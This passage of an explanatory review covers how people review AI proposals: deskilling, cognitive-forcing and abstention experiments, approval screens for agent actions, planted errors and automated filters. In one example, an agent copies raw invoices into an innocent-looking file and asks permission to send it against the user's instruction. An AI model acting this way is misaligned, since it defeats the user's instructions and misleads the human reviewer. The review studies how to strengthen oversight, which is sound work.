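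The strongest part of this evidence is that one person made fewer candidate plans, since this concerns what she did as well as how she felt. It shows only that she practised less, though, and making fewer plans may have been sensible if the AI's first one was good. The evidence that skill had declined comes mostly from people's own accounts. In one workshop, the researchers asked "a couple of" dosimetrists to make a plan without AI, and it took them longer than it used to. But this was an informal exercise, and the paper describes no timed test from before the AI was introduced.

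The study may have influenced what people said. Staff spent a year discussing how AI affects their expertise and drawing cartoons about it, which may have led them to interpret an ordinary slow day as a loss of skill. Partway through, the researchers also added a display to the system showing who had made earlier decisions and why, so participants weren't reacting to the AI alone.

Even so, the interviews describe a way of losing skill that the colonoscopy studies couldn't have detected. A dosimetrist who makes fewer alternative plans gets less practice at the work the AI now does first, but her finished plans may stay good as long as the AI is running.

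## Which forms of review keep people thinking

A hospital that wanted its dosimetrists to keep producing their own treatment plans could make them sketch one before they open the AI's. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, a design that interrupts people so that they have to think before accepting a proposal. Other designs change the proposal itself, for example by replacing the AI's recommendation with evidence, or change how often people see proposals.

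### Deciding first, waiting or asking

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three forcing designs. Online participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that contained fewer. They picked both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements with reasons, but in a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to remove. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to do one of three things first:

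- make their own choice, which they could change after seeing the suggestion
- wait 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear
- click a button if they wanted to see it.

People who choose before seeing the AI's answer can compare it with their own. The researchers expected waiting for the AI's answer to have a similar effect, because people would form a guess in the meantime. They also expected people who had asked for a suggestion to pay more attention to the reasons given for it.

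The analysis covered 199 people. These are the results for choosing which ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions, but overall accuracy hardly changed. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these figures imply that on meals with correct suggestions, people were right about 72% of the time when they saw the suggestion at once and about 67% of the time with forcing. Forcing therefore seems to have made people reject more good suggestions as well as more bad ones. That could be worthwhile in a hospital, where a missed error may do far more harm than a needless objection.

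The effect was also smaller on a stricter measure that counted the whole replacement. On that measure, forcing reduced the share of people who followed wrong advice only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting.

People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but on average they did not like or trust them significantly less. What dislike there was came from people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy demanding thinking. These people also seemed to benefit most. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of their replacement ingredients that were completely right from 2% to 11%, compared with a rise from 3% to 6% for the others. But both groups improved by similar amounts at choosing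 the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% for those with a high need for cognition and from 9% to 26% for the others. So the evidence that forcing mainly helps people who already enjoy thinking is fairly weak.

Later results are mixed. De Jong describes an experiment by his team in which people used a forcing design to reason for themselves when they felt able to, and otherwise relied on the AI. According to *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles language models play in decisions, some studies suggest forcing can make automation bias worse.

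The wording of a forcing question may matter too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to look for assumptions behind the plan, and another had to consider how the result would differ if a key step changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

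People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but the difference was significant only when they were compared with the "what if" group, not with people who had no questions. However, in a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people, those who looked for assumptions were less likely to give accurate feedback than those who had no questions. Tasks with planted errors also appeared easier in this model, although people had done worse on them. If a label in the model was reversed, that would explain both contradictions, and the adjusted result would then be that looking for assumptions made accurate feedback more likely.

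Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, but they performed worse with them. An employer who chose a design based on reviewers' preferences might pick the wrong one.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

People who decide first still see the AI's recommendation afterwards. In 2023, Miller proposed that systems should not give a recommendation at all. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, explains how this would work for a diagnosis. The AI would name the most likely diseases and offer evidence for and against each, and the doctor would choose what to look at and when. Miller argues that this fits how people decide, since they tend to narrow the options by intuition and then weigh the pros and cons of those left. A recommendation makes them start from the AI's answer and work backwards.

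An experiment by Le and colleagues supported the idea. People judged whether house prices were low, medium or high. They made better decisions when given evidence than when given a recommendation, and they took no longer.

Kornowicz's own experiment did not. He gave 375 people in Germany 20 facts about each of four individuals, such as their age and education, and asked how likely each one was to earn more than the median income. He scored the answers with

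Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the individual did earn more and 0 if not. Lower is better. Someone who said 80% would score 0.04 if the individual earned more and 0.64 if not, while always answering 50% scores 0.25. Afterwards, participants described how they had decided.

| Help from the AI | Brier score | Seconds per answer | Facts mentioned afterwards |
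|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 | 3.1 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 | 2.0 |
| Evidence | 0.185 | 56 | 1.7 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 | 1.9 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 | 1.6 |

The last row is closest to Miller's proposal. It had the worst score, but the differences could be due to chance, partly because each person gave only four answers. More clearly, people in every AI group mentioned fewer facts than people without AI. Leaving out the recommendation did not lead people to describe more of their own reasoning, although those who had read the AI's evidence may not have bothered to list it. Only 63% of the people who could request evidence opened both sides every time.

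This was a hard test for Miller's idea. The AI's score was only 0.178, so people could learn little from it, and its evidence only showed how it had weighed facts already on the screen. The explanations in the nutrition quiz, which did help people learn, could supply a fact they didn't know. Miller also meant his design for infrequent, high-stakes decisions, whereas these participants were guessing strangers' incomes for a bonus of at most £6.

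### Comments on the reviewer's own plan

The person can also propose while the AI reviews. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 21 people, most of them experienced investors, who built a portfolio from 31 funds on a simulated trading site. Each person used two assistants in random order. RecommendAI suggested which funds to buy and sell. ExtendAI required people to write a plan with their reasons, then inserted comments into it about risks and gaps.

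| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the task | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Funds examined | 13 | 20 |
| Increase in countries covered | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Confident in their decisions | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing the results | 43% | 67% |

People took twice as long with ExtendAI as with RecommendAI, and spent about half of that time writing. They looked at more funds and spread their money over slightly more countries, but RecommendAI users balanced theirs slightly better across industries. The researchers did no significance tests because there were so few participants, so these differences may be due to chance. The satisfaction figures also depend on prices the researchers invented.

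The study is more useful for what participants said about timing. Those with a half-formed plan found ExtendAI's comments helpful, while those who had finished thinking often looked for agreement. One participant warned that "if the AI assistant has confirmed my thought, then I will be overconfident". Reviewers who work this way should probably ask for comments while their plan is still rough. Eleven participants preferred RecommendAI and ten preferred ExtendAI, so at least some people will accept extra work to think for themselves.

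ExtendAI may be better for skill because people have to produce a plan themselves, which they don't practise when they choose from an AI's options. The study didn't test whether they became better at planning.

### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

The AI can also leave people some of the work by giving no advice on some decisions, which researchers call abstention. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how this affects people's response to the advice they do get. The 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance. For each one they chose an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then switch.

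One group got advice on every decision. The other group was told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and saw "No advice available" for two decisions. These were picked at random by the researchers, who then measured how often people switched to the AI's answer in the last two decisions, when everyone got advice.

Among the 115 people who rated their own financial expertise highest, occasional abstention by the AI raised acceptance of its advice from 38% to 53%. Among the others, acceptance fell from 73% to 68%, which could be due to chance. Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts interested. When their first answer was wrong, those who always received advice switched 57% of the time early on and 41% later, while those who sometimes received none switched 61% of the time early on and 67% later.

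Wolczynski and colleagues think that experts tire of weighing one recommendation after another. The experts did report less mental burden with abstention, but the researchers estimate that the lighter burden raised acceptance by only about 2 percentage points, out of a difference of 15.

The AI's advice was always sound in this experiment, so nobody could make a mistake by following it. Accepting more of it therefore doesn't show that people reviewed it well. With a less reliable AI, the same effect might lead experts to accept more errors.

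Abstention could still help reviewers keep their skills, because they would have to handle some cases alone. A system that abstained only when it was unsure would leave them the hardest cases. If it also abstained at random, they would practise on ordinary cases too, and their employer could compare how well they did with and without advice.

### Approving consequences instead of commands

Requests from coding agents and office assistants often lack the information a reviewer needs to judge them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and, several steps later, asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, and the request doesn't show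 that the file contains raw invoices.

The researchers built an approval screen that quotes the user's original instruction, shows the exact action and states its consequence, in this case that the attachment contains raw invoice rows. Reviewers can open the record behind each statement. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
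|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging that information by consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further. After adjustment, the rate was 7.9 points lower than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests with either screen.

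The trade-off would be different at work, where unsafe requests are much rarer. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are unsafe and people behave as they did in the study. With the consequence screen, people would approve about 31 fewer unsafe requests than with the short description, but they would also refuse about 580 more safe ones. They would probably also become less alert, as people do when errors are rare.

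Grouping actions into fewer, larger approvals might help keep reviewers thinking. If an agent takes 20 actions and each has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Someone who approves all 20 together would find a problem in nearly one request in five instead of one in a hundred. The high rejection rate for Claude Code's plans suggests that people do examine larger proposals. However, larger requests are also harder to check. Hossain and colleagues kept the number of approvals the same, so they didn't test this idea.

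### Planted errors and practice without AI

Employers can also plant errors so that reviewers see them more often. Airport security does this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags and then shows screeners whether they caught the weapon. Employers could do the same with an AI's prescriptions by inserting a wrong dose, as long as the system removed it before it reached a patient.

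Feedback on planted errors would also correct a reviewer's estimate of the AI's accuracy. The programmer in the earlier example noticed about 5 errors in every 100 proposals and concluded that the AI was right 95% of the time. If she learned that she had caught 60% of the planted errors, she could work out that the AI had probably made about 8 errors per 100 proposals (5 ÷ 0.6). This only works if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

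Telling reviewers which errors were planted might also answer Bainbridge's objection that such errors make people distrust the machine. But it is unclear how many errors an employer would need to plant. The hospital radiologists missed far fewer cancers when half of the scans showed one, and no employer would plant errors in half of an AI's proposals.

Scheduled work without AI is the most direct way to give people practice. Aviation authorities similarly encourage airline pilots to fly by hand. This need not reduce accuracy much. In the earlier hospital example, doctors who had kept their skills were right 80% of the time alone and 85% with the AI. If they worked alone on one day in ten, their overall accuracy would be 84.5%, half a percentage point lower than if they used the AI every day.

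On those days, doctors could instead record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Patients would still benefit from the AI, and the hospital would have a record of what its doctors can do alone. But doctors might try less hard if they knew they would see the AI's answer afterward.

Regularly doing some work without AI may not be enough to maintain skill. The Polish and Japanese colonoscopy doctors all continued to treat some patients without AI, but only the Japanese doctors maintained their detection rate. In research on fading skills, occasional practice slowed the decline. The pilots' results suggest that practice should cover the thinking the AI has taken over, such as navigation, as well as flying by hand.

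Two more proposals concern how employers organise review. The first is to rotate reviewers between tasks. Rotation might help someone who is bored after an hour of approvals, but the GitHub reviewers became more likely to approve over months, and an afternoon on other work may not undo that.

The other proposal is to audit long runs of approvals by having a second person review some of them from scratch. A long run can be a sign that the reviewer has become passive. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the active reviewer from the first example, who catches half of the errors and overturns 2% of the good proposals, would object to about 4.4% of proposals. She would approve 100 in a row only about 1% of the time, while the nearly passive reviewer would do so about 61% of the time. But if the AI were right 99.5% of the time, a good reviewer who rarely raised false alarms would often approve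 100 in a row too. A long run is therefore a reason to check the proposals, but it doesn't prove that the reviewer has stopped reading them.

### Which designs preserve skill

There is some evidence that cognitive forcing and showing people the history behind an action both help them catch errors at the time, but much less about how these methods affect skill. Each of the six experiments described above took place in a single session, so none tested people without AI weeks later.

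The MIT news-checking study comes closer because, over four weeks, people judged each item before discussing it with a chatbot. Their unassisted judgement did not improve, though deciding first might have prevented a larger decline. The most encouraging case is professional Go, where play improved once players could study a program's analysis after their own games. However, this evidence does not come from an experiment, and reviewing one's own games is very different from approving a hundred prescriptions a day.

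De Jong gives several reasons why success in one session may not last. People may get used to a forcing question, as they do to a warning, and learn to answer it without thinking. Those who reflect only when the software prompts them may not develop the habit of reflecting, and would then have neither the AI nor the prompt if the system went down. Experts may find it tedious when software withholds a proposal they could easily judge. Employers who pay for speed may prefer a rival tool that doesn't slow anyone down.

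### Automating some of the reviews

If people can properly examine only a limited number of proposals, it may be better to automate the easy reviews and let them concentrate on the rest, as Hossain and colleagues recommend for agents. In a test without human reviewers, their software blocked actions that broke the user's instructions or that it couldn't assess. One agent's unsafe actions fell from 52 in 120 runs to 6, while the harmless tasks it completed fell only from 104 to 100.

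Automated checks can also make the remaining errors easier for people to find, because errors then make up a larger share of what people review. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 proposals, 20 of them wrong, and a person who reviews them all misses 30% of the errors, as the radiologists did in their normal work. Six errors get through. Now suppose a filter first approves 882 of the 980 good proposals and 2 of the 20 bad ones. The person reviews only the remaining 116, of which about one in six is wrong. If she misses 12% of the errors among them, as the radiologists did when cancers were common, about two more errors get through, for a total of four.

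The filter has to be good for this to work. With these figures, automation lets more errors through than full human review if the filter approves more than about 20% of the bad proposals. (The limit is probably lower in practice, because the 12% comes from a session in which half of the scans showed cancer.)

In Hossain and colleagues' main test, the software detected 107 of 120 violations, marked 6 as uncertain and missed 7. If people handled the uncertain cases, about 6% of violations would still be missed. But when the researchers gave the software incomplete records, it detected only 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps. It may have marked some of the rest as uncertain, so the share it missed is unclear.

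Automation is easiest to justify where people already fail at the review. In Anthropic's study, the automated check blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers refused. The testers would lose little useful practice if they were no longer asked to approve those commands.

A trainee doctor, by contrast, learns what a healthy scan looks like by reading hundreds of them, and a filter that passed her only the doubtful ones would take that experience away. A hospital could avoid this by also sending her a random sample of the scans the filter had approved, without telling her which they were. Her readings would also help the hospital estimate how many cancers the filter was missing.
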